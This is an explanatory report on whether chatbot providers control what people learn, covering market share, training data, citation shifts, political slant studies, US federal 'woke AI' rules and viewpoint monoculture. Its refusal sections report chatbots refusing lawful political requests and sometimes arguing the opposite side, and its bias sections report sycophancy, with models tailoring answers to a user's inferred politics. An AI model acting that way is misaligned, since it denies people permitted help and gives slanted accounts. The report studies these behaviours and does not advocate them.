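# Do a few AI chatbot providers threaten free inquiry as epistemic gatekeepers?

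## What control does a chatbot provider have over what people learn?

A chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out requests in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a system that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it. Only a few companies, called providers, run chatbots for the public: OpenAI has ChatGPT, Google has Gemini, Anthropic has Claude and xAI has Grok. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and Google's parent company reported 950 million monthly users of the Gemini app in July, according to *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), a market count by the marketing firm Momentic.

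As people take more of their questions to chatbots, critics have begun to call the providers gatekeepers. A gatekeeper is a person or firm that decides which information reaches others, and in what form. Newspaper editors, librarians and search engines have long done this. The critics fear for free inquiry, which means being able to ask any lawful question, meet opposing answers and check the sources behind them. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects a similar freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025), of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, use the covenant as a standard for assessing chatbots, but acknowledge that it does not bind companies. A provider that refuses a lawful question therefore does not breach the covenant, and the critics object instead to the power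 it holds.

Someone who asks a chatbot receives a finished answer and cannot see what it leaves out. The same few models answer hundreds of millions of people, so a single change inside one company can alter what all of them read the next day. In its strongest form, this worry does not depend on bad intent or partisan slant, although several studies have found such a slant. *Invisible Source Skew* (Klonick and DiResta, 2026) describes how routine product decisions, each sensible on its own, can together reshape public knowledge while outsiders have no way to inspect or contest them. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, has voiced a similar fear about who controls people's "information diet".

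### One answer in place of many links

A search engine shows a ranked list of pages that match a query, and the reader picks a link, opens it and sees who published it. A chatbot writes the answer itself. It may search the web first and may attach links, but the reader can stop at the answer. In *From “Googling” to “Asking ChatGPT”*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, Çetin, Stanusch and Faddoul (2025) argue that this blurs the line between finding information and generating it. They add that a platform can take down an existing post, whereas a chatbot provider has to prevent or redirect an answer as it is generated. Critics therefore have no fixed list to examine and can study only the answers the model produces when they ask.

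Search was never neutral, nor is it very competitive. Google holds over 80% of the market worldwide, according to figures that Çetin and colleagues cite. Older gatekeepers were biased too, but Klonick and DiResta argue that readers could at least see the source and identify the institution that had made the choice. A list of links also lets anyone who distrusts the top result easily check another. A chatbot user can instead ask for the opposing case or a source, which may serve a patient user better than ten links. How well this works depends on choices the provider has already made about training data, post-training, which web sources to use, and what to refuse.

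### Training data

A model's general picture of the world comes from the text its developer collects. Much of that text is public, but companies have started to buy material that nobody else can see. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million and won a bankruptcy auction for the internal data of Spirit Airlines, a failed American carrier. The data included roughly 100 million emails and 500 million workplace chat messages. Klonick and DiResta point out that a working company would never hand over such records, so models may learn how businesses operate disproportionately from businesses that collapsed. The sale was not yet final when they wrote, and they concede that nobody outside Google knows how the company would use or weigh the data.

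Training data gives a provider only crude control over what people learn, and other parties can influence that data too. Governments that control the press in a language also shape the text available in that language. Scholars at American universities found that models built in the United States are vulnerable to this influence when they learn from such text, according to *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech*, an Associated Press story carried by PBS. Outsiders can rarely trace an answer back to its origins. None of the eight providers that The Future of Free Speech examined in 2025 discloses its datasets.

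### Post-training and written rules

Post-training is the later stage, in which a provider teaches a model how to answer and what to refuse. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or score sample answers, and further training makes the preferred kinds of answer more likely. Those who write the raters' instructions strongly influence what counts as a good answer to a contested question. After release, the provider can change the system prompt, a standing set of instructions that the model receives before the user's question, without retraining the model.

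Meta reported that its Llama 4 model, released in April 2025, refused to engage with fewer than 2% of debated political and social topics, compared with 7% for the previous version. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues count this as progress, and most users would probably agree. It also means that a company controls how open its chatbot is about politics and could just as easily make it refuse more often.

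Users can learn little from the published rules about how a provider has set its chatbot. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues compared the hate-speech rules of eight providers with human rights standards, which require a restriction to be clear enough for people to know what it forbids. xAI had no such rules. Of the other seven providers, only Mistral AI, a French company, listed precisely which groups its rules protect. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, prohibited "hateful", "offensive" or "vulgar" content without further detail. Vague rules leave users unable to tell whether a model's response reflects a deliberate policy or an accident of training, though they do not prove that the model behaves badly.

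### Choice of web sources

Many chatbots now search the web while composing an answer, a technique known as retrieval. This keeps answers current and gives the provider a second, much faster way to decide which sources the chatbot relies on.

The sources a chatbot cites can change within days. Promptwatch, a company that tracks these citations, found that the discussion site Reddit supplied an average of 3.83% of the citations in ChatGPT's search answers between July 18 and August 7, 2026, among the largest shares of any site. On August 8 ChatGPT changed the way it sends out search queries, and Reddit's share began to fall. From August 14 to 17 it averaged 0.52%, a drop of 86%. OpenAI gave no public explanation. Klonick and DiResta, who describe this decline, also recall an earlier one in September 2025, from roughly 10% to about 2%, which analysts spent weeks trying to explain. One leading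 explanation was an obscure change at Google, which had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once, but another analytics firm doubted that this could account for the whole decline. Reddit's share fell even though it had a data licensing deal with OpenAI, reportedly worth $60 to $70 million.

Citations are a rough measure of influence, and the change may have improved the answers, since anonymous posts about chemotherapy vary in reliability. Even before August, more than 96% of citations went to other sources. But only OpenAI can tell whether the answers improved. Such decisions also affect how many people visit websites. Search Engine Land reported that visits from ChatGPT to the websites it tracks fell from 448,412 to 213,345 in one month, probably because of a change to the model.

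Providers may also keep citing a source after it has stopped being updated. When Klonick and DiResta checked Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's models write, in August, it appeared not to have updated an article since April 24, 2026, and more than 13,000 suggested corrections were waiting in its queue. By one independent estimate, there were still about 356,000 citations of it across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Jared Sine, an executive at the domain-name seller GoDaddy, also writes in *Don't Let AI Become the Internet's Gatekeeper* (2026) that licensing agreements between AI firms and news organisations in some cases help those outlets appear prominently in answers. GoDaddy has a commercial interest in the open naming system that Sine proposes instead.

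Outsiders can also influence a chatbot's answers, which limits the provider's control. Before the American midterm elections of 2026, Ben Torres Ezrick, a former marketing chief of the video service Rumble, used AI to build a voter-information site called the Ballot Brief. He wanted to influence what chatbots tell people about the election. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests that The Washington Post published on October 30. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit voter guides, but began linking to the Ballot Brief frequently in the second round of tests. The site had merged two candidates named Robert Garcia into one profile. It also credited Senator Jon Husted with supporting a bill that had passed before he took office,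 and Copilot repeated that error to the Post.

Ezrick does not work for any of these companies. The provider owns the system that selects sources, but whoever studies that system most closely can benefit from it, and the provider may not notice. A company could presumably drop the Ballot Brief as abruptly as ChatGPT dropped Reddit, but until it does, someone outside the company is using its power as a gatekeeper.

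### Refusal

Refusal is the bluntest control and the easiest to test. Some refusals are uncontroversial, since providers have to stop people from using their models to produce child sexual abuse material or incite violence. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues call such safeguards natural and necessary, but they object to refusals of lawful requests.

The Future of Free Speech's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (February 2024) tested six chatbots. Some prompts asked for the main arguments behind a disputed statement, such as that transgender women should not compete in women's tournaments or that white Protestants hold too much power in the United States. Others asked for Facebook posts for and against such statements. The chatbots refused more than 40% of the prompts and often produced arguments for one side but not the other, though the researchers described the second finding as anecdotal.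 An article by the researchers, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *AI chatbots refuse to produce ‘controversial’ output* (2024), gave the number of prompts as 140, but their later account, published by the American free-speech organisation FIRE, gave 268. When the team repeated the exercise in 2025, refusals had fallen to about 25%.

A larger test followed in October 2025, with 64 prompts sent to each of eight models. Refusals were again lower than in 2024. The models from xAI, Meta and Mistral AI answered most openly, and the one from the Chinese company Alibaba was the most restrictive on sensitive subjects. Every model except DeepSeek's was more likely to set out abstract arguments than to write a social media post making the same case. The Future of Free Speech's *AI Laws and Chatbots Face a Global Free Speech Test* (2025) also ranked Grok 4 first, followed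 by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 and Mistral Medium 3.1, with the two Chinese models last. That ranking combines behaviour with written policy and transparency, so Meta and Mistral rank low despite their models' open answers. With 64 prompts per model, a single refusal changes a score by about 1.6 percentage points. The team sent its prompts through the interface for software developers, so a public app with its own system prompt might respond differently.

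In a newer test, the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created to review its content decisions, asked models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI to write flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that the models were significantly less willing to criticize regimes that restrict free expression, refusing 34% of those requests compared with 14% for permissive countries. The Oversight Board could not determine why. The cause may be bias in the training data or the companies' concern about legal risk. Either way, a user in a free country can face limits that resemble another country's censorship laws.

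Users can see when a chatbot refuses a request and go elsewhere, but a chatbot can also answer with a different viewpoint from the one they asked for. Researchers at Princeton University, working with The Future of Free Speech, found that when they asked for a social media post opposing a given view, some models wrote one supporting it 22% of the time. Users will usually notice when a post they requested argues the wrong side, but they could easily miss a subtler change in an answer about a subject they don't know.

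### How far the answers reach

A provider's control over a chatbot's answers matters little if few people rely on them, and so far few do for news. Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), drawn from its yearly international survey, found that 10% of people use a chatbot for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call it their main source. Use ranges from 17% in the youngest age group to 5% in the oldest. It is also higher among people who follow the news closely, who are the least likely to depend on a single channel.

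But news is only a small part of what people learn. Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* cites OpenAI's study of about a million ChatGPT messages, 52% of which asked for information or advice. Nobody has a comparable measure of how many people rely on a chatbot alone to answer a medical or historical question.

In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 countries and territories, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, against 19% from search and 17% from social media. The 4% is easy to misread because these are shares of everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news. Dividing the two rounded numbers suggests that roughly four in ten of those chatbot users click through regularly, though this is self-reported and people tend to overstate good habits. Among people who do click through, chatbot users were more likely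 than search users to say they wanted to verify the news or learn about its source. Providers also become judges of other gatekeepers, since a third of people who use chatbots for news, across a wider group of 45 markets, ask them how reliable a news outlet is.

People also see AI answers without seeking out a chatbot. Google puts short AI-generated summaries, called AI Overviews, on its results pages. Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, finds them on nearly four in ten American searches, according to The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*. Google doesn't show them for some news queries, particularly on breaking stories, but does for background questions about the news.

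Publishers fear that readers who get a summary from a chatbot will not visit the article, and visits bring in the advertising and subscriptions that pay for reporting. In Similarweb's data, news was the only major category of website to shrink over the year, by 5%, while chatbots grew by 57%. The two trends may have separate causes. If the publishers are right, chatbots would indirectly harm free inquiry, because newsrooms could afford fewer investigations and chatbots would have less reporting to cite.

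### How much of the market one provider holds

Estimates of ChatGPT's market share in 2026 range from under half to four-fifths. The high estimate comes from Graphite, a marketing agency. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, out of 76 billion across six chatbots. The low estimate comes from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that ChatGPT's share had fallen below 50% for the first time.

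| Estimate | What it counts | Month (2026) | ChatGPT's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EconoTimes, from Graphite | Web visits and app sessions, six chatbots | September | 81% |
| Momentic, from Similarweb | Web visits only, seven chatbots | September | 57.4% |
| Hale, from Sensor Tower | Monthly users | May | 46.4% |

Phone apps explain most of the gap between the first two rows, which both use Similarweb data for the same month. Subtracting web visits from Graphite's total leaves ChatGPT with roughly 84% of app sessions. A web visit ends after 30 minutes without activity, but app sessions have no such fixed rule, so several glances at a phone within an hour may count as several sessions. Graphite said in an earlier edition that it could not check the app data independently, and it disclosed that its business benefits when AI looks large.

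Sensor Tower bases market share on the number of users. 凤凰网科技's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026) reports its figures as over 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude, and the market shares are in the same proportion. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts once for each. User counts therefore show how many people have a second chatbot within reach. Sessions, which are heavily concentrated, matter more to the worry about gatekeepers because they show where people actually take their questions.

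ChatGPT's lead has nonetheless shrunk. According to Momentic, its share of web visits fell from 78% in July 2025 to 53.7% in May 2026 and had recovered only to 56.6% by October. Most of the lost share went to Google and Anthropic. ChatGPT and Gemini together still took 81% of web visits in October, and Sensor Tower estimates that the three largest assistants account for 89% of the time spent in such apps. These figures also exclude most use of Google's AI Overviews, Gemini inside other Google products and Microsoft's Copilot inside Windows.

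Few people seem to compare the three leading chatbots. Salience's *Similarweb 2026 Generative AI Landscape* (2026) counts 494 million users of ChatGPT, 310 million of Gemini and 86 million of Claude, but only 29 million who use all three. That last number is low partly because Claude has fewer users, and more people must use two of the three. A search engine is still the most common second source, as 95% of ChatGPT's users also use Google.

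## Do the leading chatbots favour one political side?

The claim that chatbots lean left began with questionnaires. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) compared models' answers to American opinion surveys with the public's, and found that leading models' answers were closer to those of educated liberals than to those of the population as a whole. *More human than human* (Motoki et al., published online in 2023) also placed ChatGPT left of centre. Other researchers found the same with newer models and in more languages, and many people took this as evidence that companies had built their own politics into their products.

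A questionnaire gives a clear score, but few people ask a chatbot to choose between "strongly agree" and "strongly disagree". The score also changes depending on how researchers run the test.

### How the test changes the score

Researchers most often measure chatbots' political leanings with the Political Compass Test, an online quiz of 62 statements. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave it in 14 languages to eight models from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, sampling 300 combinations of wording, answer format and other details. Most of the models still had average scores on the libertarian left, but the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the score. Scores near the centre are hard to interpret because, in this design, a model that answers at random also ends up there.

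In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) varied who was asking the questions, which earlier testers had left unstated. In April 2026 they gave six models the compass quiz, a Pew Research Center quiz on political types, and 1,540 questions from Pew's opinion surveys. Without an introduction, all six models leaned left on both quizzes and the survey questions. The researchers then repeated the quizzes and the 500 survey questions that most divide Democrats and Republicans, adding one sentence in which the asker claimed a political identity. The full experiment produced 30,990 responses.

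When the asker stated no identity, the models answered more like Democrats than Republicans on 70–77% of the 500 questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, that share fell to 14–43%, a drop of 28 to 62 percentage points depending on the model. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to 85–93%. The shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by how closely the models' answers matched each party's. Part of this difference arises because a model that already answers like a Democrat three-quarters of the time has little room to move further left.

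Törnberg and Schimmel attribute the pattern to sycophancy, the tendency of models to give the answer a user seems to want. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person hoped to hear, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. On this account, a standard test partly measures sycophancy toward a presumed left-leaning academic.

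That can be only part of the explanation. Törnberg and Schimmel also posed as a student, a retiree and an "ordinary American". The student got almost the same answers as an asker with no stated identity, and the other two moved the answers to the right by less than a tenth as much as the conservative Republican did. If the left lean came mainly from tailoring answers to academics, posing as a retiree should have made more difference. The sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can also be read as an instruction to answer as one, and they accept that this almost certainly explains some of the shift. The models do lean left for a user who reveals nothing, but their answers shift easily to the right once the user reveals a conservative identity.

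### Three tests from the 2026 elections

Three studies from autumn 2026 used tasks closer to what voters might ask for, and their main results seem to contradict each other.

Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in nearly 500 American midterm races, instructing them to name one candidate and not to hedge. GPT chose the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok chose the Republican 92% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Study* (2026), which summarises a report by TechCrunch. GPT picked the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

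Those percentages leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) gives the full counts for the main sample, in which Convovo asked each model about 479 races, three times per race. Out of 1,437 answers each, GPT refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, while Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times. With refusals included, GPT chose a Democrat in 75% of its answers and Grok chose a Republican in 66%, which is still a wide split.

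The two models seem to have reached their choices in different ways. Parikh reran 30 races with web search switched off. Given the candidates' names, GPT still picked the Democrat in 24 of them, while Grok refused to choose in 27. A larger run, also with named candidates and no search, put each of 479 races to the models three times. Grok refused every time in 441 races, and GPT in 43. Parikh concludes that GPT's lean comes from the trained model itself and Grok's from what it searches for and finds. Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of its answers and the social network X in 41%. If Parikh is right, a provider can give a chatbot a political slant just by choosing its web sources. The evidence for Grok is less clear, however, because every request also carried about 1,240 tokens (word fragments) of extra input that the researchers could neither see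 nor remove.

*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026), a Princeton University study, tested what ordinary users see. The team recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the vote. A browser extension sent the same questions through each person's own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which setting had produced it. The raters may be slanted, but a constant slant largely cancels out when the team compares answers given to the same person.

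ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both times with memory on. Memory had a small average effect, moving answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party, but some answers changed far more. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 without memory. With memory, the answer was rated −3 and recommended the Democrat. Most of the slant came from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial difference in tone or sources, so a user would struggle to notice it. The team calls these results preliminary and expects the numbers to change as it refines the method.

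*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) compared texts written by six models with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The researchers, led from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, sent 148,302 prompts asking for essays, speeches, social media posts and other texts on 107 policy proposals. The Social Democrats were closest to every model, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant. GPT mostly wrote neutral or mixed texts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral resembled one another.

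Grok differed most from the other five chatbots on migration, crime and gender. On a scale from −2 (opposed) to +2 (in favour), it scored +1.2 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the others averaged about zero. It opposed a third legal gender, which the others tended to support. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects these differences with Elon Musk's stated wish for a model closer to his own views (Chalmers University of Technology, *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026).

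Some of the apparent "middle ground" is a lack of commitment. The researchers coded every party as clearly for or against each proposal, at 1 or 2 points from zero, so a model that never took a side would be between 1 and 2 points from all eight parties. The actual distances run from 1.45 to 1.92. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts into categories, and the planned check by human readers was unfinished when the paper appeared.

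| Study | Access to the model | Request | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convovo, from 林 | Developer interface, with web search | Name one candidate | Party chosen, leaving out refusals |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | Users' own ChatGPT accounts | Candidates' positions, news, voting advice | Change in slant when memory is on |
| Bruinsma and colleagues | Developer interface, one prompt at a time | Essays, speeches and posts on policy | Support for a proposal, distance from parties |

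All three results can be true because they measure different things. Convovo's 97% measures how consistently GPT picks the same party, not how strongly it favours it. A model with only a slight preference for Democrats would score close to 100% if the preference held in every race and the prompt ruled out a balanced answer. The Princeton questions allowed ChatGPT to avoid choosing, and it nearly always did. The Princeton study's main figure isolates the effect of memory, so it does not show where the answers stood politically without memory. The Swedish study's questions were about policies, not candidates.

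The political centre also differs between countries, so an answer that seems moderate in Sweden may seem partisan in the United States. Bruinsma and colleagues point to an American study with a similar design in which every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics helps explain the difference.

OpenAI objected to the Convovo study on other grounds. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the API, the interface for developers, "doesn't reflect the experience people have when they ask ChatGPT questions". The Princeton team makes the same complaint about most audits, which also don't capture how the public apps adapt answers to what they have stored or inferred about the user. Convovo itself found that the ChatGPT and Grok apps declined to answer its question.

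The objection is a good reason not to read the 97% as a description of what ChatGPT tells voters. But Parikh later used simple workarounds to get both apps to name candidates, and their choices largely matched the earlier ones. Parikh also argues that the lean could appear in answers to milder questions, such as which election issues matter most, which an app has no obvious reason to refuse. It is uncertain how many people might encounter the lean. Surveys that the Princeton team cites put the share of American adults who have used AI for election information between 8% and 40%, depending on the wording.

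### The "woke AI" critique and federal purchasing

American conservatives had turned the suspicion of bias into policy before any of these election studies appeared. In Executive Order 14319 of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, President Trump blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) for distorting what models produce. The order gives three examples without naming the companies. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but did so for people of other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. These complaints concern particular images and answers, so the questionnaire results neither confirm nor refute them.

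The order allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be nonpartisan, and forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Because the ban covers only intentional encoding, it is arguable whether it applies to a lean that a model picked up unintentionally from its training data. A provider may also be able to comply with the neutrality principle by disclosing a slant instead of removing it, since judgments that users can readily see are exempt.

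Truthfulness and neutrality may also conflict. Fulay and colleagues found in 2024 that training models to be truthful made them lean left. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), Phan, Kim and colleagues take this as a reason to correct for slant afterwards. Someone who thinks the more truthful answers are simply better would conclude that the slant should not be corrected.

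Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), turns the principles into contract terms. It gave agencies until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing rules. Vendors must supply their acceptable-use policy, a summary of how the model works and its risks, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. An agency can also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, and under the order the vendor then pays the cost of removing the model. National security systems are exempt, and the memorandum expires after two years unless the budget director extends it. The memorandum sets no score that a model must reach, so in practice vendors comply mainly by supplying documents.

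The standard wording for contracts took longer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, issued a draft clause on March 6, 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, Venable's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). Another firm's note, Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, explains that a revised draft would make contractors ensure that a model is "developed and monitored" in line with the principles and would extend obligations to subcontractors. The agency accepted comments until August 3, nearly five months after the memorandum's deadline. The visible activity over those months was drafting, and the penalties had not yet been applied.

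Critics of such rules object that a government puts pressure on speech when it defines neutrality and attaches money to its definition. The order gives some support to this objection, because DEI is the only "dogma" it names and all its examples concern left-wing bias. According to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI*, David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, has said that the order is mainly aimed at DEI. A company that depends on federal contracts has a reason to avoid answers that officials might call "woke", even if they are accurate.

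Defenders of the order can reply that it applies only to models the government buys. Under the order, the federal government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, and the memorandum sets no rules for use outside federal agencies. A vendor could also give government customers a version with separate instructions and leave the public chatbot unchanged. This fairly answers the charge of censorship, but it is less reassuring if a company finds it easier to train one model for both groups.

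The government has also applied pressure by means other than purchasing. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, has issued a statement about companies that might slant AI answers for ideological reasons. The New Republic objects that the statement's only example of a company that might be tempted to do so rests on a Fox News story about one person at Anthropic, while xAI appears once, in a footnote quoting its advertising. The commission has authority over private companies whether or not they sell to the government, so the argument about purchasing does not answer this complaint.

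### How the companies define and test neutrality

Providers say they want neutral chatbots too. OpenAI says it designs ChatGPT to be objective by default. In a statement quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Anthropic says it trains Claude to "treat different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". These aims sound similar, but the companies test for them differently.

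Anthropic's public test of even-handedness uses pairs of requests from opposite sides of a dispute. A model does well if it helps both sides about equally, or declines both requests when they are unacceptable. Esin Durmus, who co-wrote the 2023 study with Santurkar, helped create the test. OpenAI's test grades single answers for five kinds of bias. Phan and colleagues, mostly from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, point out that this method does not compare how much help each side gets.

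In their example, they asked GPT-5.5 to attack Christianity, and it listed ten kinds of harm, from colonialism to the cover-up of abuse. When they asked it to attack Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered a narrower critique of certain laws and movements. A reader who saw only one of these answers might find nothing wrong with it.

Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on several companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. The score measures how often a model treats the two sides alike, so it does not by itself show which side a model favours.

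They then built a stricter test from pairs such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. It separately scores how helpful the answers are and how evenly they treat the two sides in tone and framing. GPT-5.5 scored 76% for helpfulness but 38% for even framing, and none of the major companies' models that they list reached 50% on framing. A model can therefore help both sides and still describe one more favourably, which Anthropic's test would largely miss. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, including its own, but the researchers report that other judges ranked the models in the same order.

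A chatbot's brand is a poor predictor of these results. Among the companies' models, Grok 4.1 Fast had the best average, at 67.5%, and Grok 4.3 had the worst, at 48.4%, so a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the framing became more balanced, but the answers became less helpful by about as much. Further training a small Qwen model on roughly 1,000 prompts worked better. It raised the model's average score from 36% to 78%, above every major company's model in the comparison, and its score on Anthropic's test from 82% to 98%.

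So a provider that wants to reduce this kind of slant probably can, but it still has to decide what counts as balanced. Phan and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer on each topic, and rewarded the Qwen model for answers that fell between them. If one of those answers was more extreme than the other, the midpoint shifted toward it. The researchers acknowledge this risk, and note that the middle position on an issue is not always the one most people hold.

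## Do chatbots make people's views more alike?

A chatbot that treats left and right evenly could still narrow what people think by giving everyone the same answer. Critics call this a viewpoint monoculture, where many people get the same narrow range of views because they rely on the same or similar models. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a field planted with a single crop.

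Warnings about monoculture often combine three claims: that models give similar answers, that people who use them come to write and think alike, and that society is worse off as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. Similar answers can be harmless, as when every chatbot gives the same boiling point for water. They also may not make users more alike, since users may ignore what a chatbot tells them.

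### Why a good model can still be a problem

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), a theoretical paper by the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, models firms that rank job applicants. When all the firms adopt the same algorithm, their hiring can get worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the methods they would have used separately. This is because when the shared algorithm underrates a good applicant, every firm makes the same mistake, whereas a firm using a different method might have recognized the applicant's ability.

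Advice works in a similar way. Suppose someone asks three advisers yes-or-no questions and follows the majority, and each adviser is wrong on 10% of the questions. If their errors are independent, exactly two advisers are wrong on 2.7% of questions (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) and all three on 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so the majority is wrong on 2.8%. If all three take their answers from one model that is wrong on 10% of questions, the majority is wrong on 10%.

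| Share of questions on which | Independent advisers | Advisers using one model |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is wrong | 2.8% | 10% |
| All three are wrong | 0.1% | 10% |
| The advisers disagree | 27% | 0% |

Disagreements among advisers matter most for free inquiry because they alert the person asking that a question needs more checking. Advisers who share a model never disagree. A better model would help, but it would need an error rate below 2.8% to beat the majority answer of three independent advisers who are each wrong on 10% of questions.

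Real models fall somewhere between these extremes, and it is hard to tell where. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) examined 72 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice exam questions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Earlier researchers had found that models agreed far more than their accuracy would predict. When Jo and colleagues allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of this excess agreement disappeared.

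But Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty of each question from the same models' answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, although they probably share designs and training data. With no other models for comparison, a mistake they all made looked like evidence that the question was hard. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. They could not determine whether the exam data show real independence or a monoculture too complete to detect. It is therefore unclear how much of a second opinion people get by asking a second chatbot the same question.

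### How similar the answers are

The best-known evidence of uniformity comes from requests that have no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 answers to each from more than 70 models, 25 of which they described in detail. They turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and scored how similar the embeddings were, with 1 as the maximum.

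When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, made by rival companies in China and the United States, both used the phrase "sleek, without compromising" to describe a range of phone cases.

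In the paper's most famous example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and plotted 1,250 answers on a two-dimensional chart. They described two clusters, one around "time is a river" and the other around "time is a weaver".

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models and 12 topics. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers about time. A weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind a sculptor and a pickpocket, and there were dozens of rarer comparisons. (Some answers offered several metaphors.) In the original team's data from 43 models, a river appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in 3.3%. The supposed two clusters were one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* refers more cautiously to two "visually prominent regions"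 in the chart. The answers about time still showed little variety, but time was among the least varied of the 12 topics, so it makes uniformity look more extreme than it usually is.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues' baseline was too low. Jiang and colleagues compared their results only with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2. Almost any two answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of pairs in the original study, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The stricter baseline therefore leaves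 some similarity unexplained, though much less than the original comparison implied.

Neither team compared the models' answers with people's, though people have also described time as a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but left them out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

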